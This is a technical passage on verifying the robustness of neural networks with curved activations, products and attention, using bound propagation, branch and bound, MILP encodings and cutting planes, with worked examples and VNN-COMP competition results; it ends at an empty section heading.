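A verifier can describe a hard gate exactly because the gate has only two states, and each state leaves a linear expression. GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products of two varying signals are curved, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces them. For these operations, the verifier computes linear functions that bound the true one from above and below over the current range. If the resulting lower bound on the margin isn't positive, the verifier splits the range and computes tighter bounds on each part.

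### Lines above and below a curve

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended linear bound propagation from ReLU to sigmoid, tanh and other activations. Their method, CROWN, needs only one line above and one line below each activation. Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so the choice of lines depends on the range:

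- If the range is entirely positive, the chord between the two ends of the curve lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If the range is entirely negative, the chord lies above and any tangent lies below.
- If the range contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. If the touching point would fall outside the range, the chord replaces that line.

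GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. For a range that contains zero, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the chord as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound.

Now replace both ReLUs in the example network by GELU:

m = GELU(z1) − GELU(z2) + 0.25

The true minimum is still 0.25. On the box, z1 ≥ 0 and z1 − z2 = 1 − 2·x2 ≥ 0. If z2 ≥ 0, then GELU(z1) ≥ GELU(z2), because GELU increases for positive inputs. If z2 < 0, then GELU(z2) < 0 ≤ GELU(z1). The two terms cancel on the edge x2 = 0.5, where z1 = z2.

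A verifier that works with lines doesn't see this argument. The chord above GELU(z2) on [−1, 1] is 0.5·z2 + 0.341, and the tangent at zero, 0.5·z1, lies below GELU(z1) on [0, 2]. Together they give

m ≥ 0.5·(z1 − z2) − 0.091 = 0.409 − x2,

which falls to −0.09 at x2 = 0.5. The bound proves nothing, so the verifier splits.

### Four branches of the example

Splitting z2 at 0 and z1 at 1 gives four branches, each with its own lines:

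| Range of z2 | Range of z1 | Above GELU(z2) | Below GELU(z1) | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | 0.159·z2 | 0.5·z1 | 0.25 |
| [−1, 0] | [1, 2] | 0.159·z2 | 0.841 | 1.09 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.841·z2 | 0.867·z1 − 0.088 | 0.16 |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | 0.841·z2 | 0.841 | 0.25 |

The upper lines are chords. In the third branch the lower line is the tangent at 0.5, and the margin is at least 0.867·z1 − 0.841·z2 + 0.162. Since z1 ≥ z2 ≥ 0, this is at least 0.16. All four bounds are positive, so the network is robust on the box.

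In the second branch, the bound is 1.09 − 0.159·z2. Linear bound propagation minimises it over the whole box, where z2 can reach 1, and so gives only 0.93, because it ignores the condition z2 ≤ 0 that defines the branch. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives this as the reason a naive split on a neuron may not tighten the bounds. The β-CROWN method fixes this by adding β·z2 to the bound for some β ≥ 0. In this branch β·z2 is never positive, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.159 the z2 terms cancel, and the bound is 1.09 everywhere.

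The verifier can avoid the split on z1 by using a line with a better slope. If it splits only z2 and keeps the line 0.5·z1, the bound on the branch with z2 ≥ 0 remains −0.09. The tangent at z1 = 0.5 also lies below GELU on all of [0, 2], and using it on that branch raises the bound to 0.16. A tangent with slope 0.841, parallel to the chord above GELU(z2), gives 0.17.

### What completeness means here

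A splitting verifier can be complete in the limit, meaning that it reaches the correct verdict after finitely many splits whenever the smallest margin is not exactly zero. This requires that the bounds converge to the true function as the pieces shrink, that every relevant range is eventually split, and that the verifier also runs the network on increasingly dense sets of inputs.

If the smallest margin is positive, the error of the bounds eventually drops below it and every piece has a positive bound. If the smallest margin is negative, then because these networks are continuous, the margin is also negative at all inputs close enough to the minimum, and eventually one of the test inputs is that close. The number of splits depends on how far the smallest margin is from zero, which the user doesn't know beforehand.

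Splitting may never settle a case where the smallest margin is exactly zero. Suppose the constant in the GELU example is 0 instead of 0.25, so the margin is zero along the edge x2 = 0.5. If ties count as robust, the verifier has to prove m ≥ 0. On that edge z1 = z2, and the bound is the lower line minus the upper line for the same stretch of the curve. The two lines cannot coincide on a curved stretch, so the bound is slightly negative on every piece, however narrow.

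If ties count as violations, running the network on (1, 0.5) settles this case, but only because a computer can represent that point exactly. The margin (x² − 2)² from the earlier discussion of polynomials is zero only at √2. Every input the verifier can test has a positive margin, and the piece containing √2 never gets a positive lower bound, so the run doesn't end. Whether another method could always decide such cases for networks with exponentials is the open question described earlier.

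### Optimising the slope

Choosing slopes by gradient descent requires a line that remains a valid bound as its slope changes. Developers have usually worked out a formula for each activation by hand. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLiR, a method that replaces these formulas with one rule. For any slope a, the upper line for a function f on [l, u] is a·x + b, where b is the largest value of f(x) − a·x on the range. The lower line uses the smallest value instead. Both lines are valid for any slope, so the optimiser can change a freely.

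For sigmoid, tanh and ELU, the largest value occurs at an end of the range or where the slope of f equals a, and a formula gives those points. GELU and SiLU have no such formula, so SLiR encloses the function between two piecewise-linear functions and optimises over these, which only requires checking the ends of the segments. It builds the enclosure using a bound L on how steep the function can be. Given a known value f(x0), the function can't drop below f(x0) − L·|x − x0|, and combining these lower bounds from several points gives a sawtooth below the curve. The algorithm repeatedly evaluates f at the sawtooth's lowest point until the sawtooth is close enough to the curve.

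SLiR also restricts slopes to those found on the convex hull of the curve, because any steeper or flatter line gives a worse bound across the whole range than one with an allowed slope. The optimisation was unstable without this restriction.

Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN, which also optimises slopes. Neither method split ranges in these tests. They used 100 test images per network, with ε = 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

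| Network | No attack found | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, MNIST | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| SiLU, MNIST | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| SiLU, CIFAR-10 | 61 | 5 | 23 |

For SiLU, SLiR certified as many images (76 and 23) with its starting slopes as with optimised ones, so its advantage must come from the initial lines. On sigmoid and tanh networks, where α-CROWN has good hand-made bounds, the results were nearly equal (33 each, and 21 against 20), and SLiR took about 40–55% longer. SLiR's main benefit is that adding a new activation takes little work. The shared activations took 154 lines of code in SLiR, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

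### GenBaB

Shi and colleagues' GenBaB adds splitting on any non-linear operation to α,β-CROWN. It follows the branch-and-bound scheme described earlier, with these steps:

1. While computing the first lower bound on the margin, the verifier stores, for every neuron it might split, the linear functions of the input that bound that neuron.
2. For each candidate neuron, the verifier estimates what a split would achieve. It updates the lines of only those operations that the neuron feeds directly, and carries the bound on the margin back to the neuron. It then substitutes the stored linear functions, which takes the bound straight to the input without passing through the layers in between.
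3. It splits the range of the neuron with the best estimate at a precomputed point.
4. It computes a proper bound for each part, with the split condition included through multipliers such as β above.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the parts that remain, handling many of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

The substitution in step 2 is the main difference from an earlier estimate for ReLU networks by Bunel and colleagues, which drops the linear terms instead of carrying them to the input. The loop doesn't look for counterexamples, so a separate attack program has to find them.

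The choice of split point matters because a curved function has no natural place to split, unlike ReLU, which bends only at zero. Before verification, GenBaB goes through the possible ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. For each range, it finds the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts, and saves it in a table. For an operation with two inputs, it uses steps of 0.1 and minimizes volume instead of area. Building the table took 49 to 112 seconds for networks with a single type of activation and about 12.5 minutes for LSTMs and vision transformers, but each model needs it only once.

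An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence while updating an internal memory, multiplies that memory by a sigmoid gate and also passes it through tanh. GenBaB therefore splits the range of a signal rather than the range of a single operation. One split of the memory's range tightens the bounds on both operations, and the split point in the table is based on the sum of their areas.

Most experiments used adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with ε = 1/255 and a 300-second time limit. Shi and colleagues removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and those on which an attack succeeded, so the results cover only the hard cases.

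| Network | Images | Certified without splitting | Certified by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden units | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
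| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

On the smaller GELU network, always splitting in the middle and using the older estimate certified 64 images. The new estimate raised this to 74, and the precomputed split points raised it to 82. On the larger GELU network, neither change helped, and the simple version also certified 39 images.

The vision transformers are weaker evidence for splitting general operations than the table suggests, because they contain ReLUs as well as products, divisions and exponentials. On the two transformers shown, splitting only the ReLUs certified 47 and 55 images, compared with 49 and 56 for the full method. A benchmark from electricity-grid planning is weaker evidence for the same reason, since it combines ReLUs with sines, products and squares. GenBaB verified all 22 instances with no known counterexample, compared with 16 without splitting,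 but splitting only the ReLUs, chosen with the same estimate, verified 21. The sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU networks are better evidence because they contain no ReLUs.

Splitting also achieves little when the first bounds are very loose. With ε = 8/255, splitting raised the number of certified images only from 34 to 35 for the smaller GELU network. For an MNIST tanh network with six layers of 100 units, trained without regard to robustness, the number stayed at 65, although attacks failed on 94 images.

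The same experiments showed that an earlier verifier gave unsound results for one sigmoid network. It had reported 96 of 100 images as certified, but an attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at least four of those certificates must have been wrong.

### Step envelopes

Li and colleagues enclose the activation curve between two staircases instead of two lines. They divide the range of a pre-activation into cells. In each cell, the lower step is the activation's smallest value and the upper step is its largest. The user can encode both staircases as a MILP with the staircase constraints given earlier, and the solver's search over cells replaces explicit splitting. The MILP yields lower and upper limits on the smallest margin. The network is robust if the lower limit is positive and vulnerable if the upper limit is negative.

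In the GELU example, the steps behave as follows:

| Cell width | Cells per unit | Lower limit on m | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −0.16 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.025 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The worst case arises at a border between cells, where the encoding allows a pre-activation to be in either adjacent cell. With cells of width 0.2, the input (1.3, 0.5) makes both pre-activations 0.8. The solver can put z1 in the cell below, whose lower step is GELU(0.6) = 0.435, and z2 in the cell above, whose upper step is GELU(1) = 0.841.

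Halving the cell widths halves the error. Li and colleagues prove in general that the error is at most C·Δ, where Δ is the largest cell width and C is a constant for the network. If the smallest margin m* is not zero, any Δ below |m*|/(2C) guarantees a verdict. C contains products of the activation slopes and weight sums of successive layers, so it can grow exponentially with depth.

A smooth curve needs far fewer lines than steps because a line's error falls with the square of its width. The four branches above, with two pieces per unit, had an error of 0.09, and steps need about 50 cells per unit to match it. The advantage of steps is that they turn the whole problem into a standard MILP, or a search over binary variables for an Ising machine.

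GELU and SiLU need one more step because they first fall and then rise. After the first layer, the encoding knows each pre-activation only through a lower and an upper value. It takes the lower step at the lower value and the upper step at the upper value, which is valid only for a function that never decreases. Li and colleagues therefore write the activation as the difference of two non-decreasing functions. GELU falls to −0.17 at about z = −0.75, so one such choice is:

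- The first function is 0 up to that point and GELU(z) + 0.17 afterwards.
- The second is −GELU(z) up to that point and 0.17 afterwards.

Subtracting the second function from the first gives GELU everywhere. The next layer applies its weights to the first function and the same weights with reversed signs to the second, so the network's output doesn't change. This doubles the number of activation variables in the layer.

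Li and colleagues tested the steps on their sigmoid network for MNIST, using 100 images and nine radii from 0.02 to 0.18. The true share of robust images fell from 94% at the smallest radius to 1% at the largest. As the number of cells per unit rose from 2 to 64, the share of images with a definite verdict approached 100% at every radius.

### Products of two bounded signals

Let x lie in [x_l, x_u] and y in [y_l, y_u]. The McCormick inequalities bound the product p = x·y by four planes:

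- p ≥ y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l
- p ≥ y_u·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_u
- p ≤ y_u·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_u
- p ≤ y_l·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_l

Each inequality follows from multiplying two factors of known sign. For instance, x − x_l and y − y_l are never negative, so neither is their product, and expanding that product gives the first inequality. If x is a gate variable between 0 and 1, these are the four inequalities used earlier for a gated signal. They are exact there because the solver eventually sets the gate to 0 or 1, where the upper and lower planes meet.

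When both signals vary continuously, the planes leave a gap around the true product. For x in [0, 2] and y in [−1, 1], they allow any p from −1 to 1 at the centre (1, 0), where the true product is 0. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges. Halving one range halves this error, and halving both divides it by four.

The McCormick inequalities treat x and y as separate signals, so they give loose bounds on a function of one variable. SiLU, for example, is x·σ(x). On [−1, 1], σ(x) lies between 0.269 and 0.731, and at x = 0 the inequalities allow a product as low as −0.23, even when σ(0) is fixed at its exact value of 0.5. The tangent 0.5·x gives the correct value of 0. This probably explains much of SLiR's advantage over α-CROWN on SiLU networks, since α-CROWN splits functions into elementary operations when it has no custom bounds for them.

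Many language models have feed-forward layers that contain a real product of two signals. *Hista and Numca* (2026) defines the activation in such a layer, SwiGLU, as the SiLU of one signal times another signal. It works as a smooth gate. For a small example, take the gate signal g = x1 + x2 − 1 and the value v = x1 − x2 on the usual box, with output p = SiLU(g)·v. The upper bound on p falls as the verifier does more work:

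| Method | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.46 |
| Chord for SiLU and McCormick inequalities | 1.10 |
| The same, with g split at 0 | 0.97 |
| The same, with g split at 0 and v at 1 | 0.73 |

The last bound is the true maximum, reached at (1.5, 0.5). In the piece that determines this bound, g is in [0, 1] and v is in [1, 2], and the chord gives SiLU(g) ≤ 0.731·g. The fourth McCormick inequality, with SiLU(g) as x and v as y, gives p ≤ SiLU(g) + 0.731·v − 0.731. Together they give p ≤ 0.731·(v + g − 1). Since v + g = 2·x1 − 1 is at most 2, p is at most 0.731.

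LSTM gates have almost the same form as SwiGLU layers, since they multiply the sigmoid of one signal by another signal. GenBaB's modest gain on LSTMs, from 16 to 20 verified images, suggests that SwiGLU layers would also be hard to verify at realistic sizes.

General-purpose global solvers, such as BARON and SCIP, automate this procedure. The user writes the equations, including products and exponentials, and the solver constructs the relaxations and splits the ranges. It stops when the proven bound is within a tolerance of the margin at the best input found, so a margin within that tolerance of zero remains unsettled here too. These solvers do not exploit the network's layered structure and are practical mainly for small networks.

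### Attention scores and softmax

A transformer's attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies each entry of one token's query by the matching entry of the other's key and sums the products. In GPT-2 small, each score is a sum of 64 products. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer then multiplies by the values, creating a second set of products.

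*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounds each product with one plane below and one above, so that linear bounds can pass through the layer. The McCormick relaxation has two planes on each side, and neither is always tighter. In the example with x in [0, 2] and y in [−1, 1], the lower planes are −x and x + 2·y − 2. At (0, −1), the first is exact and the second is too low by 4, and at (2, 1) the reverse is true.

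Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The larger of two lower planes A and B equals A + ReLU(B − A), so the verifier can apply existing relaxations of ReLU. The usual lower line for ReLU turns this maximum into a weighted average of A and B, and one of their two methods optimises the weights. GenBaB optimises the same kind of average. Liu and colleagues report tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks with sentiment classifiers, but their baseline was the 2020 method, which uses fixed planes, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over GenBaB.

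Bounding each softmax weight separately ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1. If three scores each lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight lies between 0.16 and 0.58, and the three upper bounds sum to 1.73. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for the softmax as a whole. Shi and colleagues compared these bounds with their own method, GenBaB, on three small attention networks for MNIST. On the largest network, linear bounds without splitting certified 176 of 500 images, the softmax bounds certified 206, and GenBaB certified 232. Attacks failed on 482 of the images, so GenBaB certified less than half of those that might be robust.

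*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) argues that the main difficulty comes from the product of query and key rather than from the softmax. The paper studies how far the output of a single attention head can move in a chosen direction. If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, each confined to a box.

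Ataei also explains why verifiers that bound one operation at a time give loose bounds on attention. They bound each operation for its own worst input and add up the errors, although no single input is the worst for all the operations. His alternative keeps the products in one joint optimisation problem. It represents the lower side of the exponential exactly, since the exponential is convex, and uses a chord for the upper side. The error then shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius.

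On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, these bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. They cover changes to the normalised input tokens of one head at a time, so they don't certify the output of the whole model. For complete transformers, replacing the softmax and other difficult operations before training may be more promising.

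## Solving the encoding and reading the result

A solver must determine whether any combination of unit states, or any piece of the input range, contains a counterexample. Its running time depends mostly on how many of these cases it can rule out together. The example network illustrates this when ε rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes both of its units unstable. Then x1 ranges over [0.4, 1.6] and x2 over [−0.6, 0.6], so z1 lies in [−0.2, 2.2] and z2 in [−1.2, 1.2]. The margin is still m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.25.

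### One run of branch and bound

1. **Attack.** The verifier runs gradient descent on the margin from several random starting points. The lowest margin it finds is 0.05, for example at (1, 0.6). This is no counterexample, but it proves that the minimum is at most 0.05.
2. **Bound.** The triangle relaxation of both units gives a lower bound of −0.45, at the input (0.6, 0.6). The real margin there is 0.05, so this is a false alarm.
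3. **Split.** The verifier divides the problem on the sign of z2.
4. **Prune.** If z2 ≤ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.25. If z2 ≥ 0, the second unit outputs z2. Since ReLU(z1) is never below z1, the margin is at least z1 − z2 + 0.25 = 1.25 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.05. Both bounds are positive, so the verifier discards both branches.
5. **Stop.** No branches remain, and the verdict is "robust".

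The attack comes first because it takes little time and a counterexample ends the run at once. The choice of split also affects how many branches the verifier has to close. If it splits on z1 first and keeps the original range of z2, the bound stays at −0.45 in both branches, so each needs a further split on z2 and the run ends with four closed branches instead of two.

### Choosing a solver

The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN decided every image on a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, in about two seconds on average. On a network with only 500 ReLUs, it left half of the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The large network's training had made it easy to verify but reduced its accuracy to 29%. The small network was 99%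 accurate and had not been trained to be easy to verify.

On the same 500-ReLU network, Liao and colleagues also tried three other methods with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Method | Time limit | Images certified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (branch and bound) | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
| Full MILP | 10,000 s | 40% | 6,100 s |
| Marabou (successor of Reluplex) | 10,000 s | 28% | 6,200 s |
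| nnenum (exact sets, CPU only) | 10,000 s | 49% | 4,995 s |

The full MILP certified the same share as branch and bound but took six times as long. A MILP solver computes a tighter bound in each branch by solving a linear program, while bound propagation on a graphics processor handles far more branches in the same time. When few units are unstable, the tighter bound is worth the extra time.

A reasonable first choice depends on the activations, the number of unstable units and the claim:

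| Situation | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear network with few unstable units | MILP | Exact, and returns the minimum margin as well as a verdict |
| Binarized network | MILP with the layer-by-layer constraints described earlier | Whole-number sums remove the problem of ties |
| Hard gates where ties matter, or a claim with complicated logic | SMT | Accepts strict inequalities and any mix of "and", "or" and "not" |
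| Network with few inputs | Branch and bound on the input range | Few directions to split |
| Many unstable ReLUs | Branch and bound with bound propagation on a graphics processor | Handles thousands of branches in parallel |
| GELU, SiLU, sigmoid or attention | The same, splitting the ranges of curved operations | No exact linear encoding exists |

A tight relaxation can settle hundreds of unstable units without a split, so no fixed number of them separates the MILP cases from the others. The user can find out which case applies by running an attack, computing bounds once, and counting the units that remain unstable.

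NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also applies the main idea of SMT to branch and bound. It records each failed combination of unit states as a logical clause, as SMT solvers do, and uses fast bounds to test each new combination.

### Cuts learned from closed branches

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, which turns each branch closed during branch and bound into a linear constraint, or cut, that applies to all the other branches. Normally, the result of closing a branch is used only for that branch. BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN.

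Suppose the verifier made the poor choice above and split on z1 first. It then split on z2 and closed the branch with z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. Let a1 and a2 be the 0/1 variables of the two units, with 1 for the sloping piece. No counterexample has both variables at 0, so BICCOS adds the cut a1 + a2 ≥ 1. For a closed branch that fixes the units in a set P to 1 and those in a set N to 0, the cut is

(sum of a_i over P) − (sum of a_i over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

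The only 0/1 combinations that violate it are those inside the closed branch.

A cut that involves many units excludes very little, so BICCOS tries to shorten it by scoring the influence of each unit in the branch and dropping units that are unnecessary for the proof. In the example, z2 ≤ 0 alone gives a bound of 0.25, so the cut becomes a2 ≥ 1. This fixes the second unit on its sloping piece everywhere and raises the relaxation bound for the whole problem from −0.45 to 0.05, so the verifier can stop without examining the remaining branches. BICCOS also grows many shallow search trees before the main search, solely to collect cuts.

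These cuts remove real behaviours of the network. For example, the cut a2 ≥ 1 excludes the input (0.8, 0), which has z2 = −0.2 and a margin of 1.05. The cuts are safe for a yes-or-no verdict because the verifier has already proved that the excluded inputs have positive margins. However, the lowest margin left after the cuts may be higher than the network's true minimum, so a user who wants the minimum has to account for the closed branches too.

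An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a MILP solver, which may find none on large networks before time runs out. BICCOS gets its cuts from branches that the verifier has to examine anyway, and Zhou and colleagues report hundreds of useful cuts in a run. They verified more instances than earlier tools on a wide range of benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet residual networks that were too large for GCP-CROWN's solver-generated cuts.

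*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, another way to reuse bounds, which the developers of α,β-CROWN added in 2025. A bound that is too weak to verify a whole branch may still verify part of it, and the verifier can discard that part. In the example, linear bound propagation gives m ≥ 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.15. This bound is positive wherever x2 is below 0.23, so only the strip with x2 between 0.23 and 0.6 still needs checking. On that strip z2 is at least −0.37 instead of −1.2, which tightens its relaxation. The developers say that the technique cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

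### 0/1 variables for selected units only

Giving branch and bound more time often helps little on hard networks. Liao and colleagues tested six networks not trained for easy verification, with between 500 and 16,634 ReLUs. Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of certified images by at most five percentage points, and one network showed no increase. Each additional split can double the number of branches, while the number a verifier can process grows only in proportion to the time.

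Their alternative gives 0/1 variables to a few important units and relaxes all the others. It works through the network layer by layer and solves a small MILP for each neuron's lower limit and another for its upper limit, so that later layers start from narrower ranges. This requires many MILPs, but the time to solve each one grows exponentially only with its small number of 0/1 variables, and a computer can solve the MILPs for different neurons in a layer in parallel.

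The bound depends on which units get 0/1 variables. In the example with ε = 0.6, a variable for the second unit alone raises the bound from −0.45 to 0.05, which proves robustness, while a variable for the first unit alone leaves it unchanged. At the relaxed solution (0.6, 0.6), z1 is 0 and the first unit's relaxed output is 0, which is correct. The second unit has z2 = 0.2 and should output 0.2, but the relaxation lets it output 0.7. Correcting that error accounts for the entire 0.5 increase in the bound.

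Liao and colleagues use the same idea to choose which units to encode exactly. They solve one linear program with all units relaxed, then use its solution to estimate how much encoding each unit exactly would improve the bound. They prove that this estimate is never too low, so a unit with a small estimated improvement can safely stay relaxed. For the same accuracy, their method needed about one sixth as many 0/1 variables as an earlier rule that used only the weights leading out of the previous layer.

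The full verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit to settle the easy images, then applies the small MILPs to the rest. On the six networks, the largest of which had more than two million parameters, α,β-CROWN alone left 20–58% of images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Hybrid MILP reduced this to 8–15%, taking an average of 46 to 420 seconds per image. The method is incomplete because most units stay relaxed, so some robust images will never get a proof, however long the program runs. The tests covered only ReLU networks.

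### Separating the 0/1 variables from the rest

Benders decomposition divides the work between two solvers. A master problem containing only the 0/1 variables is solved to give a candidate state for every unstable unit. A linear program then checks whether any allowed input with those states has a margin of zero or less. Any such input is a counterexample. If there is none, the proof of this identifies which states together rule out a counterexample, and a conflict cut added to the master problem forbids that combination.

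Suppose the master problem first gives a1 = a2 = 0 in the example. The linear program finds no counterexample, and its proof uses only the state of the second unit, so the cut is a2 ≥ 1. The master problem next gives a1 = 0 and a2 = 1. The linear program again finds no counterexample. Its proof again uses only the state of the second unit, because ReLU(z1) ≥ z1 for either value of a1, so the new cut is a2 ≤ 0. No assignment satisfies both cuts, so the network is robust. Two linear programs were enough to rule out all four combinations of states.

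Li and colleagues, whose logarithmic encoding appeared earlier, use this decomposition in their solver and report that it was up to 13.41 times faster than their chosen baseline. That figure is the best case among their tests and doesn't indicate the typical speedup. The method suits their aim of running on Ising machines because it keeps the continuous variables out of the master problem. However, a conflict involving many units produces a cut that excludes few combinations, so the master problem may need a very large number of rounds.

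### Finding low margins sooner

The accelerations described so far mainly help to prove robustness. On a vulnerable network, the run ends when the verifier finds a counterexample, so a better search for low margins can shorten it. The network's margin at any allowed input is an upper bound on the minimum margin, and the input that minimizes the relaxation is a natural one to try. With ε = 0.65, the relaxation reaches its minimum of −0.55 at (0.65, 0.65). The network's own margin there is −0.05, so the verifier has a counterexample before it does any splitting.

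A more thorough search fixes every unit in the state it has at a promising input, then minimises the margin over all allowed inputs that produce those states. The network is linear over those inputs, so this requires solving only one linear program. For a ReLU network, the solution is always an actual allowed input, and the minimum found is the network's true margin at that input. The verifier can repeat this search in each branch.

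Good upper bounds also show how much work is left. In the run with ε = 0.6, the attack found a margin of 0.05 and the two branches gave lower bounds of 0.25 and 0.05, so the minimum margin is exactly 0.05. A user who wants the minimum margin rather than a verdict can stop once the upper and lower bounds are close enough.

### How the competition scores tools

VNN-COMP is the main public comparison of verifiers. Its organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark should total at most six hours. A correct verdict earns the same points whether it takes one second or the full limit.

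The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. In 2026, for example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers, where it solved 63.3% of the instances. A tool's total is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

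The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the other benchmarks go into an extended track. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular-track instances and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

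SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, served as a baseline. It runs an attack and then bound propagation with optimised slopes, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Attacks alone evidently find most of the counterexamples, and more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of those methods because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

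The gap varies widely between benchmarks, as the results that Ladner and colleagues give for 2026 show. The time limits are averages per instance.

| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 116 s | 49.5% | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 30 s | 81.7% | 84.4% |
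| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks, up to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Challenging Certified Training | Convolutional networks trained for robustness | 360 s | 18.3% | 63.3% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the proposers chose the instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image that plain CROWN can certify, and the certified-training benchmark deliberately includes instances on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out. Liao and colleagues, however, complain that most instances across the whole competition are easy enough to solve within tens of seconds, and that developers have therefore tuned their tools for such cases.

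### Activations other than ReLU, and the largest networks

Several benchmarks in both years contain other operations, usually alongside ReLUs. The instance counts are for 2026.

| Benchmark | Operations other than ReLU | Parameters | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ml4acopf (electricity grids) | Sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 4,000–680,000 | 69 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | Softmax and products in attention | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
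| NN4Sys (database and video systems) | Sigmoid | 33,000–37 million | 194 |
| Dist Shift (sheared digits) | Sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 72 |
| Traffic signs | Sign | 905,000–1.8 million | 45 |
| cGAN (image generation) | Attention, in some networks | 500,000–68 million | 21 |
| Collins Aerospace | Leaky ReLU, squares | 1.8 million | 6 |

The YOLO benchmark has 72 instances and uses a simplified object detector that also contains sigmoids. In 2025 the grid, transformer, traffic-sign and YOLO benchmarks were in the extended track. By 2026 they had received enough votes from teams to move to the regular track, which suggests that support for such operations is spreading.

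α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cGAN instances. For the others in the regular track, the totals give a lower limit on the number solved. It left 209 instances unsolved, 91 of them in cGAN and three ReLU benchmarks. Even if the other 118 were all in the grid, transformer, sigmoid and traffic-sign benchmarks, it would still have solved 534 of their 652 instances, or 82%. Like GenBaB's results, this is weak evidence about purely smooth networks, because most of these networks contain many ReLUs. The transformers are also tiny, with two or three layers, and use batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends, instead of the usual layer normalisation.

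The largest network in both years was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs that uses ReLU and max-pooling. Its 18 instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Changing one pixel leaves far fewer units unstable than changing all of them, so a solved VGG16 instance may be little evidence that ordinary robustness can be verified at that size.

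### Reporting unfinished runs

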